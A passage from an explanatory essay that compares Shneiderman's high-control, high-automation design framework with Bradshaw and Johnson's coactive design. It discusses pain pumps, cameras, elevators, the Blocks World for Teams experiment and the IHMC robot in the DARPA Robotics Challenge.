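He thinks some devices belong elsewhere. Where there is no time for a person to act, as with airbags and pacemakers, he wants full machine control, with careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring once the device is in use. Piano playing belongs in the opposite corner, along with bicycle riding, baking and playing with children, because people do these things for the pleasure of mastering them. Software might help a pianist practise, but a machine that played the piece would defeat the purpose.

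Shneiderman also marks two danger zones. Excessive automation lies along the right-hand edge, and his main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Excessive human control lies along the top, where a system leaves people free to make deadly mistakes. Designers can prevent many of these mistakes with an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action until some condition holds. For example, pilots can engage reverse thrust only after a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the aircraft is on the ground. A breath-test lock stops a drunk driver from starting a car, and the door of a self-cleaning oven won't open above 600°F. Software can similarly reject a number outside a permitted range.

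Interlocks are a clear case of automation reducing human control. A breath-test lock, for example, automatically stops a drunk owner from driving the car. Shneiderman approves of such locks, so he must accept that automation sometimes reduces control and be claiming only that it need not. He also admits that some of these choices are hard. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, considers a car that cannot go more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit. It would save many lives, but it would also slow down a parent racing to hospital with an injured child. He leaves the question open, asking readers whether they would buy the car.

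### Four ways to build a pain pump

Shneiderman's most detailed example is a device that gives pain medication to patients who are recovering from surgery, have severe cancer or are in a hospice. He describes a design for each quadrant.

The simplest design is a morphine drip that delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals. It has little automation and gives the patient little control, so someone in sudden pain gets the same dose as someone asleep.

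A more automated pump chooses the doses itself, perhaps varying them with the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. But the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels, so the patient has information that the pump lacks. This is a good reason for human control even if the pump is intelligent and reliable.

A third design gives the patient a trigger to squeeze for another dose. To prevent an overdose, an interlock disables the trigger for six to ten minutes after each dose and limits the total over one to four hours. A patient can get about ten doses an hour if the wait is six minutes, or about six if it is ten, however often they squeeze.

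The fourth design, in the upper right, keeps the trigger and adds sensors and machine learning, which set a dose suited to the patient and the disease and prevent an overdose. Patients can find out how the pump works and why it limits the medication. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps, respond to power cuts and other failures, and review the records to improve the next model.

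The fourth design may give the patient less control than the third, contrary to what Shneiderman suggests. He says the patient with the simple trigger controls the dosing, the frequency and the total amount, within the limits. In the fourth design the machine chooses the dose, so the patient loses one of those choices. He could reply that the patient wants relief without danger, and that a well-chosen dose provides more of it. That is reasonable if control means getting the outcome one wants. But a patient who is still in pain and wants a larger dose than the software allows would have reason to disagree.

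The control centre gives more control to the hospital. A nurse who can see that a pump has failed is better able to help, but the patient has no more say than before. Because the chart has a single axis for human control, it can show an increase when staff gain control, even if the patient loses some.

### Who decides what in a camera

Someone taking a photograph with a phone chooses where to stand, what to include, how far to zoom and when to press the button. The software sets the aperture, the focus and the colour balance, and compensates for shaking hands and difficult light. The screen shows roughly the picture the user would get by pressing the button at that moment. The user can turn the flash on or off or set it to automatic, and can crop or brighten the picture afterwards.

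A defender of the trade-off could say that this is just a division of labour. The person controls the composition and the camera controls the exposure, so each task is still at one end of a single scale from human control to automation. Shneiderman left himself open to this objection when he told TechTalks, in an article republished as The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022), that designers can combine "high levels of automation for some tasks" with human control over creative tasks and matters of personal preference. If his case rested only on dividing tasks in this way, the camera would rate high on both control and automation only because he had added up different tasks.

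Focusing is a better example because the user and the camera both contribute to the same task. Suppose a phone camera focuses on a bush instead of the person standing behind it. The user touches the person on the screen, and the camera refocuses. With a manual camera, the photographer would have to choose what should be sharp and also adjust the lens. The phone automates the adjustment and still lets the user choose the focus, at least for anything they can touch on the screen. This is Shneiderman's clearest counterexample to the claim that more automation necessarily means less control. To reject it, one would have to say that turning the lens by hand is itself part of control.

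An older camera shows how much a user's control depends on the interface. During the second debate in 1997, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was photographing the event with that camera, and almost all his pictures turned out unusable. The camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the frame. Wexelblat didn't know this and pointed it at the stage, so it focused on the poster in the background. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat as its user, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design without appropriate feedback. A modern phone automates far more than that camera did, yet its user has more control over the focus because they can see a focusing mistake before taking the picture and correct it with a finger.

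### Who decides what in an elevator

An elevator passenger chooses whether to go up or down and which floor to go to. Buttons light up when pressed, a display shows which floor the car has reached, and a tone sounds when it arrives. Almost everything else is automated, including which car to send and where to position the cars as demand changes during the day. The doors open only at a floor and don't close on anyone, and three layers of safety systems prevent the car from falling even if a cable breaks. Firefighters and furniture movers can override the normal controls.

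The elevator is weaker evidence than the camera. A photographer who dislikes the camera's choice of focus can change it, but an ordinary passenger can't tell the elevator to send a different car. Passengers have control in the sense that they reliably reach the floor they want. Shneiderman mentions that the automated design replaced a human operator, and passengers may have had the same control then. The operator lost all control over the car, so whether automation gave people more or less control of elevators depends on whether one considers passengers or operators.

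### Rules for the interface

Shneiderman thinks designers can reach the upper right by following rules he calls the Prometheus Principles. Many of these rules come from direct manipulation.

Interfaces should be consistent, so that people can express what they want and revise it without learning a new method each time. The objects and actions of interest should stay visible, so that people don't have to guess what the machine is doing or remember which commands exist. Actions should be quick, incremental and reversible. This rule probably adds the most to control, because people can try a small change, see the result and undo it if they don't like it. It also covers the stopping and redirecting that Sheridan and Verplank left out of their list of elements. For example, someone can pause a dishwasher to add a plate, or switch an oven from baking to broiling to brown a chicken.

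The remaining rules concern the information people get from the machine. Feedback should acknowledge each action, as the lit elevator button does. Without the light, a passenger couldn't tell a slow elevator from a broken button. Progress indicators help people decide whether to wait or step in while there is still time. A completion report shows that the machine has finished, so people can check the result and move on to the next step.

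None of these rules requires the machine to do less, so Shneiderman expects designs that follow them to combine high control with high automation. Engineers can improve the algorithms that move the elevators and designers can improve the buttons, independently of each other. Shneiderman drew this distinction in 1997, between what users see and what happens underneath.

However, designers can't always follow the rules. Nobody can take back a dose of morphine, so the pump needs a lockout, which partly substitutes for an undo button by giving each dose time to take effect before the patient can ask for another. An airbag can't be incremental or reversible, which is part of the reason it belongs in the lower right.

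### How much the examples prove

The camera's focus is enough to refute the claim that automation necessarily reduces control. But Shneiderman also recommends combining high control with high automation as the goal for many new products, and his evidence for that is thin. He picked the examples himself, and most of them are familiar devices with narrow functions, such as thermostats, ovens and elevators.

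These devices are also unusually predictable. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, supports Shneiderman's general approach but lists elevators and washing machines among automated systems that are not AI. They follow fixed rules, so they do the same thing every time. Xu contrasts them with chatbots and automated vehicles, whose behaviour may be uncertain and may change as they learn. A good display can show a passenger where the elevator is going because its next move is settled. Designing such a display is harder when even a machine's makers can't predict what it will do.

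In the 2020 paper, Shneiderman also writes that well-understood, predictable tasks, such as changing gears in a car with an automatic transmission, belong in the lower right. Designers need the upper right for complex and poorly understood tasks, which he places at the research frontier. By this test an elevator should be in the lower right, and he does say that standardised settings such as elevator shafts can come under greater computer control. So one of his best-known successes is a task for which, on his own account, human control matters least. For harder tasks he relies more on proposals. For instance, he describes the advanced pain pump as something designers could build and doesn't report how well it works.

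Shneiderman points out that early automatic transmissions performed poorly and took decades to improve, and that drivers can still take control on steep hills and icy roads. If good controls usually come with long refinement, it is unfair to expect them in a new technology, but there is also reason to be cautious about promising them.

The chart has no units, either, so a device's position on it is a matter of judgement for now. Shneiderman calls for objective measures of control and autonomy, tied to particular tasks, as an important direction for research. Comparing two designs for the same task is easier, because it only requires judging which is more automated and which gives more control. That works well enough for the old and new cameras, but the comparison is much less clear for the third and fourth pain pumps, because the newer design adds some kinds of control and removes another.

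In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman urged his audience to "be a scientist and report on real users doing real tasks". His 2020 paper supports the framework with examples rather than studies of this kind. In another paper that year, he said he expected some people to challenge his ideas and others to refine them or validate them through research. The framework was then a promising way to think about design, but he had not yet shown that designers who used it would build better machines.

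### Limited attention and unwilling users

Specialists in human factors make a more practical objection: using controls takes attention. A person photographing a friend or riding an elevator has little or nothing else to do, but a nurse, a pilot or a driver has several tasks at once. According to Hornbæk and his co-authors, people can generally combine tasks without doing either worse only when the tasks have become automatic, such as speaking while walking. Watching a machine that may do something unexpected is not automatic in this way. A nurse with six patients might have less control over the ward if every pump offered more settings and sent more messages, even if each pump seemed excellent on its own.

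Shneiderman's plans for road traffic raise the same problem. He imagines regional centres that adjust speed limits according to the weather and other conditions. Their staff would have more control over traffic, but drivers would have to keep checking the current limit as well as watching everything else.

Many people also don't understand the automation they already have. In a University of Iowa survey of more than 2,000 drivers, reported in Safety+Health's *Most drivers confused about vehicle safety technologies*, 40 per cent said their vehicle had behaved unexpectedly at least once. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead, caused the most uncertainty, at 65.2 per cent, compared with 45.3 per cent for tire pressure monitors and 35.6 per cent for lane departure warnings.

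The result for adaptive cruise control is awkward for Shneiderman, who lists it among the automations that give drivers better control over their speed. It may do so for drivers who know when the car will brake, but it could unpleasantly surprise those who don't. Still, the survey doesn't show that automation caused the confusion. Many drivers were also unsure about tire pressure monitors, which only give warnings. The 40 per cent figure also includes both drivers surprised once in ten years and drivers surprised every week.

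Other users understand the system well enough but would rather not control it. Maes said in 1997 that people choosing a film sometimes want to be "couch-potatoes" and wait for a suggestion. Shneiderman's book compares the digital camera, which offers many choices, with the Roomba, which has a couple of buttons and vacuums by itself. ZDNET remarked in its review that people love Roombas. But drivers appear to prefer partly automated features that require them to stay engaged in driving, according to *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, a survey by IIHS, an American road safety institute. This may be because mistakes matter much more in driving than in vacuuming.

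Shneiderman anticipated some of this. Each part of his book ends with a chapter he calls a "skeptic's corner", which, according to HFES, presents counter-arguments to his main points. The Next Web reports his reply to two common arguments for leaving out controls, that people make many mistakes and that few users will ever learn the controls or bother with them. He says the right interface can deal with both problems, and that in practice, letting people activate, operate and override a system can make it safer and more reliable.

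His reply is convincing for the phone camera. Touching a face to focus on it takes almost no learning, and the control is easy to add because people who never use it still get their picture. Mistakes matter little because they can take another. Where mistakes are more serious, interlocks can prevent some of them. But adaptive cruise control is harder to fix this way, because drivers have to know its limits before they reach a situation it can't handle. That requires training, which most car owners will not seek out.

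Shneiderman says less about people who stop paying attention. He accepts that fatigue, distraction and complacency can make people less vigilant, and suggests using AI to engage and alert drivers, equipment operators and medical staff and to give them immediate feedback on their performance. This could help someone whose mind has wandered, but it could also distract someone who is already busy, and alerts would not restore skills the operator has lost.

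Shneiderman acknowledges this gap at the end of the 2020 paper, where he lists fading skills and the difficulty of staying vigilant among the remaining questions. These are Bainbridge's ironies, and adding a second axis doesn't remove them. A designer can put a machine in the upper right when it goes on sale because its controls are excellent. Ten years later the controls may be just as good, but the people who are supposed to use them in an emergency may have hardly touched them.

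## The case for dropping scales and designing for interdependence

Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Matthew Johnson of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), and David Woods of Ohio State University, think designers should work out what the person and the machine need from each other, and use the answer to decide what to automate. They think asking how much to automate is the wrong place to start, because automating part of a job changes the rest of it. Someone now has to set the machine's goals, keep track of what it is doing and fit their own work around it.

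Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, listed the beliefs they wanted designers to give up:

1. Autonomy is a single quantity.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning future systems.
3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can build into a machine.
4. "Autonomous systems" really are autonomous.
5. A fully autonomous machine no longer needs to work with people.
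6. As machines become more autonomous, they simply replace people or multiply what people can do.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

Few engineers would agree with the last of these as worded. The myths better describe how organisations plan. The US Navy, for example, started a programme because it believed more autonomous machines would let it run large ships with smaller crews. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, such plans overlook the work that the machines create. A household robot may do many chores, but its owner now has to set its goals and check its progress, which takes different skills from doing the chores. People also rarely keep the time a machine saves them, because organisations use each improvement to get more work done or to get it done faster. Woods and Erik Hollnagel call this the law of stretched systems.

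The fourth myth is partly about language, because calling a machine autonomous means little without naming a task and a setting. No machine can cope with every situation, and almost any machine looks autonomous if its task is narrow enough. A thermostat works well by itself in an ordinary house but would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Johnson and colleagues make the same point about the driverless cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race run by the US military's research agency. The cars were fully autonomous at following the course, but none of them could have gone to buy groceries.

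### Over-trust, under-reliance and burden

Bradshaw and his co-authors replace the single scale with the two senses of autonomy introduced earlier, self-sufficiency (what a machine can do unaided) and self-directedness (what it is free to do without outside control). They put these on a chart and name the problem that designers face in each corner:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
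|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | Not well understood |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden | Under-reliance |

A robot that carries medicines around a hospital is a burden if it can do little and staff have to steer it through every door. If the hospital lets it roam a crowded ward although it often fails to detect people, the hospital trusts it too much. If it can find its own way safely but a porter still has to walk beside it, the hospital relies on it too little. NASA did the same when its engineers closely managed the early Mars rovers. Designers should try to raise a robot's ability to work unaided (self-sufficiency) and its freedom from outside control (self-directedness) together, so that the two match.

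Even a robot with the right amount of autonomy can fail the people around it. Suppose it stops outside the pharmacy. A nurse waiting for a drug can't tell whether the robot is broken, queuing for the lift or about to move, so she doesn't know whether to fetch the drug herself. Even if the robot is working as it should, she is worse off than with a porter she could telephone. Woods calls such machines "strong silent automation". The crews in the nuclear simulator, who reported worse cooperation with the more automated procedures, may have had a similar complaint.

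This chart looks like Shneiderman's but has different axes. His horizontal axis is automation, which is close to self-sufficiency, although a machine can be capable of work that nobody lets it do. The vertical axes differ much more. Shneiderman's measures how much control people have, while self-directedness measures the machine's freedom from control. Reducing that freedom doesn't always give people more control. If an automatic safety rule stops the hospital robot from entering a ward, the robot is less free, but the nurse who wanted it to go in has no more control than before. Shneiderman's goal is the upper right corner of his chart, because people have a lot of control there. The upper right corner of this chart holds highly capable, self-directed machines, with a warning that people may not understand them.

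Bradshaw and his colleagues therefore accept some scales. They say that autonomy needs "at least" two dimensions, and they use the chart to diagnose what is wrong with a system. They object to using a scale as a plan in which each step up counts as progress.

### Why they reject levels

Johnson and colleagues' most persuasive objection to levels of automation is that the order of the steps is unreliable. On the ten-level list, a computer that offers a set of options ranks below one that recommends a single option. But they ask what happens if the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to find them. A navigation app that shows a driver three routes may have discarded a fourth that the driver would have preferred. The driver makes the final choice, but the app has influenced the outcome more than its low level suggests.

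They also object that the levels mix different kinds of work. Selecting an action is part of the task itself, while asking for approval or reporting a result is a way of coordinating with someone. Ranking both on one scale encourages designers to think they can move a function from the person to the machine and leave everything else unchanged.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reached a similar conclusion. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many department-funded studies of levels of autonomy and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". It called them counter-productive because they directed attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. They also gave the false impression that a vehicle could operate at one level for a whole mission. In a passage that Bradshaw and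 colleagues quote, the board points out that a mission consists of many changing functions, some of them simultaneous, and that person and computer can divide the work differently for each one. The board's presentation slides advised the department to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

This is good support for dropping levels, but weaker support for the alternative that Bradshaw and his colleagues prefer. The committee's replacement framework still asks designers to allocate functions between the human and the computer, although the allocation can vary with the phase of the mission and the rank of the people involved. The committee also thought the armed forces were making too little use of proven automation, such as automatic landing and automatic return to base when a drone loses contact.

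According to a report for the US aviation regulator that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, some airlines gave up fixed levels of automation after learning from use that a strict hierarchy didn't fit the cockpit. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently. A pilot might steer by hand while the automatic throttle holds the speed, or set the thrust by hand while the autopilot steers, and neither is obviously the higher level. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

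Drilling engineers also found levels unhelpful for design. At the 2014 workshop where nobody would say that levels were useful, the speaker, a software architect at the oil services company Schlumberger, told Jamieson that his group considered them an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on highly automated nuclear plants, they faced other questions that levels didn't help answer. For example, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should do so.

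These cases show that practitioners in two industries found that a scale of automation levels described their systems poorly, but not that automation leaves human control intact. An airline could drop its levels and still find that its pilots' manual skills were fading.

### Three requirements

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) call their alternative coactive design. *Coactive Design* describes two kinds of dependency between people and machines that share a job. Some are hard, meaning the job can't go ahead unless someone meets them. For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. Others are soft, meaning the job could go ahead but would go better with help, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. The paper suggests that soft dependencies often separate great teams from good ones.

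Meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person who gets a guide dog to help avoid obstacles then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Automation does the same, so a designer who adds a machine to meet one dependency has to look for the new ones it creates.

Coactive design sets three requirements for managing these relationships:

- Observability: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state, and of what it has gathered about the task and the surroundings.
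- Predictability: each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

A robot that Terrence Fong built for his doctoral research in 2001 shows how observability, predictability and directability work together. It could drive around obstacles but was unreliable at judging whether it could drive through one. When it was unsure, it sent an image to the operator's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question. The operator could see the obstacle (observability), count on the robot to ask before going ahead (predictability), and change its route by answering (directability). If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

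Airline pilots seem to depend heavily on being able to predict what their automation will do. In a report published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a working group found that pilots still confused the modes of their automatic flight systems, even when they followed the procedures for calling out and checking each mode. Observers' accounts of ordinary flights suggested that pilots avoided confusion by anticipating what a mode would do next, which took more knowledge than the procedures required.

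Doing more to meet each requirement isn't always better, because too much information can be as much of a problem as too little. Johnson and colleagues tell designers to provide enough for the relationships they have chosen to support. This partly answers the worry that a nurse with six pumps would be overwhelmed by settings and messages, although designers still have to find out how much is enough.

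### Planning a robot's footsteps

To find the dependencies, a designer fills in an interdependence analysis table. Each row lists something a step of the task requires, such as an ability or a piece of knowledge. The designer uses one column to rate how well the main performer can supply it, and the others to rate how much each supporting team member could help. The designer then swaps the roles and rates everyone again.

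The ratings are colours, and their meanings differ between the performer and supporter columns. For a performer, green means able to do the task, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means none. For a supporter, green means that help would make the work more efficient, yellow means that it would make success more reliable, orange means that the performer can't manage without it, and red means unable to help.

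Suppose a two-legged robot has to walk up to a hose and pick it up, with an operator watching from far away. In this simplified table, the ratings for the hose and for walking are based on how Johnson's team described its own robot, and the ratings for planning are an assumption:

| Requirement | Robot as performer | Operator as supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Red | Orange |
| Plan where each foot will go | Yellow | Yellow |
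| Take the steps and keep balance | Yellow | Red |

The robot can't find the hose, so the designer must give the operator a way to see it and mark its position. The operator can't help the robot balance, because commands take at least half a second to arrive and a stumbling robot would have fallen by then. The engineers therefore have to make the walking software as reliable as they can.

Planning the footsteps allows more choice. The robot can plan them itself, but it might put a foot on loose rubble that the operator would recognise. To help, the operator needs to see the ground and the planned footsteps together on the screen before the robot moves. The operator also needs to be able to shift one footstep without losing the rest of the plan, and to know when the robot will pause for a correction.

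A designer working from the ten levels would choose between a robot that proposes a plan and waits for approval (level 5) and one that starts walking unless the operator objects in time (level 6). That choice matters, but it leaves out most of what the operator needs. An operator who can't see the rubble can't judge the plan well, and a veto is a poor way to move one foot by a few inches. The four-stage model would at least separate planning from walking. The designer still wouldn't learn from it that the operator can improve the plan but can do nothing about a stumble.

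Designers can also use the analysis to see what a person would lose if a system were more automated. Johnson and colleagues considered a computer that gathers options and selects one, but does each only when asked. If it went straight from gathering to selecting, the person could no longer start the selection or see the options. This is a loss of control, as a defender of the trade-off would expect. But the designer now knows what the person has lost and could restore the list of options without making the computer wait.

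### Blocks World for Teams

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested what happens when designers increase autonomy and ignore coordination. In a simple computer game called Blocks World for Teams, a person and a software agent each moved a figure through nine rooms, looking for coloured blocks to deliver in a set order. Neither could see the other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in. The agent made no mistakes and remembered everything it had seen, but it reported only that it had finished a task.

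Each of the 24 participants, students in Delft, played under four conditions:

| Condition | What the person could hand over |
|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as entering a room or picking up a block |
| 2 | Short sequences, such as going to a room and entering it |
| 3 | Finding a chosen colour, including deciding which rooms to search |
| 4 | The whole job, including deciding which block to get next |

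The researchers predicted that more autonomy would make the agent less work to manage but harder to follow, and that at some point the second effect would outweigh the first. Participants' rankings strongly supported the first two predictions. On the team's statistical test, where a score above 7.8 would be unlikely to arise by chance, the fall in the burden of managing the agent scored 34.2 and the loss of awareness of what it was doing scored 49.7.

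The evidence that teams performed worse in condition 4 is mixed. Average completion times were longer at the highest level of autonomy, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = .20). The paper also reports that condition 4 was not the fastest for 83 per cent of participants. But because there were four conditions, about 75 per cent would have been fastest in one of the other three even if autonomy had made no difference to speed. With 24 participants, the gap between 75 and 83 per cent is two people.

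Coordination suffered, though. In condition 4 the agent blocked the person from entering a room far more often than in any other condition. It was also almost the only condition in which both players carried blocks of the same colour, which wasted one player's effort. Participants lost ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them in condition 4, but these numbers are too small to prove much. Sixty-three per cent of participants thought their team did best in condition 3, and only 17 per cent chose condition 4. One participant preferred condition 3 because it was "automatic, but still have control".

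A defender of the trade-off could reasonably cite this result as support, since people lost awareness as the machine did more. Johnson's team used Sheridan and Verplank's levels to help rank the four conditions. They attribute the result to missing coordination rather than autonomy as such, but the experiment couldn't separate the two. In each condition, participants got only the highest-level commands that the agent could handle, so the most autonomous agent was also the one they could direct least. The experiment had no fifth condition in which an equally autonomous agent announced which block it was fetching and let the person change that choice. If teams in that condition had done better than in condition 3, the result would have supported coactive design directly.

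A smaller study gives some idea of what such an agent might report. *RT4T*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes 12 people who played the game in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60 per cent of what they said was updates on their progress or findings, none of which they needed to finish the game. As the order of the blocks became more complicated, progress updates became the most common kind of message. People evidently find these soft dependencies worth talking about, though they may not want the same stream of messages from a machine.

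### A simulated robot in a disaster

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a competition to develop robots that could help after disasters. Its first phase, in 2013, took place entirely in simulation. Twenty-six teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas, which had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and attach a hose to a spigot and turn a valve. Each team attempted five versions of each task. DARPA limited the data that could pass between operator and robot to encourage teams to make their robots more autonomous.

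The IHMC team, which included Johnson and Bradshaw, used coactive design and accepted that this meant sending more data. It finished first with 52 points out of 60, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times. The IHMC team attributes its score to recovering well from trouble, and the equal number of falls is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

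Johnson and colleagues describe how the team tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. This often failed because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it either. The team then made the recording run one step at a time and displayed each movement in advance. The operator could now see a mistake coming, but the only remedy was to abandon the attempt and make a new recording. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

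Over the five hose runs in the competition, the team used an average of ten scripts per run, and half of the scripts ran without any intervention. Operators paused about nine times per run to check the robot and made about seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the operators recovered each time by trying again or using another method.

The final script was as automated as the first when everything went well, but it gave the operator much more control. This is a better counterexample to the trade-off than most of Shneiderman's household examples, because the task was hard and the machine was unreliable. It also shows why a spare method can be worth keeping. Operators positioned the robot's arms with an on-screen virtual arm for 99 per cent of arm commands. They had to move individual joints for the other 1 per cent, and without joint control the team would have failed three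 of the five hose runs.

The team also saved effort by leaving some tasks to the operator. It never built software to recognise the hose, because the operator could do that easily and more reliably. The operator dragged a virtual hose over the real one on the screen, and the robot's software used the virtual hose's position to plan where to walk. This was probably a wise decision with nine months to prepare, but it reflected the abilities of one robot in 2013. A team with better recognition software might fill in the same table differently.

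### Tools or teammates

Johnson and colleagues expect machines to become so capable that they work "less like tools and more like teammates". Shneiderman sees computers as tools and appliances rather than teammates, and he describes remotely operated robots as devices that extend what their operators can do. He thinks the word "teammate" tempts designers to imitate people instead of making better use of what computers do differently, such as searching huge databases or filling a screen with useful information. He also thinks the word obscures who is responsible when something goes wrong.

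The two sides agree about responsibility. Bradshaw and his co-authors write that only people are held responsible for consequences and only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. The two sides also agree about much of interface design. The IHMC operator could view the robot from any angle, drag objects into position, preview a movement and see impossible arm positions turn red. Shneiderman has recommended this kind of interface since the 1980s and could fairly call the system an excellent remote-controlled tool.

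Coactive design and Shneiderman's approach differ on what the machine should do on its own initiative. Coactive design treats the relationship as mutual, so a machine should take account of what the person is doing and may sometimes direct them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that negotiating over goals could be a form of directability. A designer following this idea might make a hospital pump hold back a minor message while the nurse deals with an emergency. A designer following Shneiderman would more likely keep the pump's status visible in a fixed place and let the nurse decide when to look. The first pump spares the nurse an interruption if it judges the situation correctly, but it needs information about what she is doing, and she can no longer assume that silence means all is well.

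Whether designers call a machine a tool or a teammate matters less than how much initiative they give it. A team can call its pump a tool and still let it interrupt people. Shneiderman's caution seems wise wherever a machine would have to guess what someone wants. His approach is harder to follow when people can't keep watching a display, which is often why they wanted the automation.

### The cost of the method

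Interdependence analysis takes a lot of work. If each member of a team takes a turn as the main performer, the designer has to rate every member once per turn for every requirement. A task with 20 requirements needs 80 ratings for one person and one machine, and 500 for a team of five. The designer also has to keep revising the ratings as engineers improve the machine. A scale of automation levels fits on one page, which is probably part of its appeal.

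The table doesn't produce the design, either. Johnson and colleagues admit that choosing how to meet the requirements will probably remain "more of an art than a science", and that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without their method. They claim the method makes good results easier to repeat and gives designers a way to check them.

The competition can't settle that claim. The people who invented the method also built the winning system, and they may have won because they were better engineers or had better walking software. A fair test would give several teams the same robot and deadline, with some using interdependence analysis and others using levels or an ordinary task analysis. The 2014 paper reports no such comparison. Jamieson and Skraaning, who also favor dropping levels, warn designers against replacing them with any other single idea, such as teamwork.

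## Whether control is one quantity that people and machines divide

Shneiderman's phone camera and the IHMC team's robot both do a lot by themselves, yet people can direct them well. A sceptic can accept these examples and still believe that people and machines divide a fixed amount of control. The sceptic thinks of control as making decisions, each of which is made by either the person or the machine. If the machine makes 30 per cent of them, the person makes the other 70.

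On this view, automation in the critics' examples only moves the person to other decisions. A photographer who switches to a phone no longer decides how far to turn the lens. The photographer may prefer this, but the machine now makes a decision that the photographer used to make, and no decision has passed from the machine to the photographer.

Some of Shneiderman's own advice to car designers fits the view that people and machines divide a single quantity of control. He divides driving into tasks and considers how much automation suits each one. People would mostly choose the route, while the car could do most of the parking and, in some circumstances, all of the lane-keeping. When emergency vehicles are on the road, he wants full human control, because the driver may have to follow a police officer's hand signals. A sceptic could use such a list to work out the driver's share of control.

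The sceptic is right that shares of control add up to one, but shares don't measure how much control there is to divide. Automation can add to that amount by creating decisions that nobody could make before. For example, a programmable thermostat lets someone decide that the bedroom will be 17 degrees at midnight and 20 degrees at six in the morning, which they couldn't do with a hand-fed stove.

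Decisions also differ in how much they determine. A resident who sets the thermostat to 20 degrees determines when the burner will fire over the following weeks. If each firing counted as much as the resident's choice, the machine would have nearly all the control. Counting decisions equally would also give a taxi driver, who makes thousands of small movements of the wheel, far more control over where the taxi goes than the passenger who chose the destination.

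People and machines make other decisions together. For example, air traffic software may propose a turn, which the controller then approves. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that people and machines share many functions in this way in complex systems.

The sceptic has a stronger case when a person and a machine conflict. If a patient squeezes the trigger of a pain pump during the lockout, either the patient gets the dose or the lockout holds, so a designer can give the patient more authority only by weakening the lockout. People and machines do divide final authority, but that division is separate from how much work the machine does. An elevator that firefighters can override, for example, is just as automated as one without an override.

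### Setting the target and making the adjustments

Critics reply that control is mainly about outcomes. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes a technician who regulates an industrial oven by hand. The technician reads the thermometer, compares the reading with a target temperature, turns the dials to reduce the difference, and reads the thermometer again. An automatic controller can run this whole loop while the technician still chooses the target.

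The sceptic is right that the technician no longer carries out most of the control loop, and the critics are also right that the technician has kept the part that determines what the oven does and may now get the right temperature more reliably than before. The critics' description is closer to what people usually want from an oven, but it assumes that the controller works and that the technician would notice if it didn't. Schrills and Franke point out that users of a heating system run by a neural network may be unsure when and how the heater turns on.

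Shneiderman develops the reply by distinguishing four types of control, including degree of control, shared control and evolution of control. He uses degree of control in place of levels of automation, and his examples are the thermostat and cruise control. Under shared control, people control some features of a system while the computer handles others. For example, someone using GPS navigation chooses the destination, means of transport and departure time. The software then offers routes based on traffic, and the user picks one that is shorter, more scenic or free of certain roads. Evolution of control refers to changes over years, as engineers make a device more reliable and people learn to use it.

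The remaining type, time frames of control, is the strongest answer to the sceptic. A machine can have control from moment to moment while people have it over longer periods. Shneiderman finds at least four time frames in aviation. Automatic systems adjust an aircraft's engines every millisecond, and the pilots control the aircraft from minute to minute. Ground controllers and airline managers make hourly decisions about speed, altitude and changes to the flight plan. Airline managers also make weekly maintenance decisions, using recorded data on each aircraft's engine performance. If the engine system makes one adjustment per millisecond and the pilot makes one decision per minute, the engine system makes 60,000 decisions for each of the pilot's, but that wouldn't mean the pilot has almost no control over the flight.

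NASA's Mars rovers are his other main example. A rover steers around obstacles by itself while pointing its antenna and solar panels in the best directions. Controllers on Earth choose where it should explore, deal with equipment failures and pursue unexpected opportunities. They cannot steer around each rock as it appears, because radio signals take minutes to reach Mars.

Bradshaw and colleagues use the early rovers as an example of under-reliance, saying that NASA "micromanaged" them for fear of costly failures. This is compatible with Shneiderman's account, because he describes a division of labour that works well and they describe early missions that fell short of it. By the sceptic's measure, the engineers who directed more of a rover's actions had more control. But if they left useful abilities unused, the rover probably explored less than it could have. NASA had good reason to be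 cautious, though, because nobody could go to Mars to free a stuck rover, and losing a rover would mean losing all control over it.

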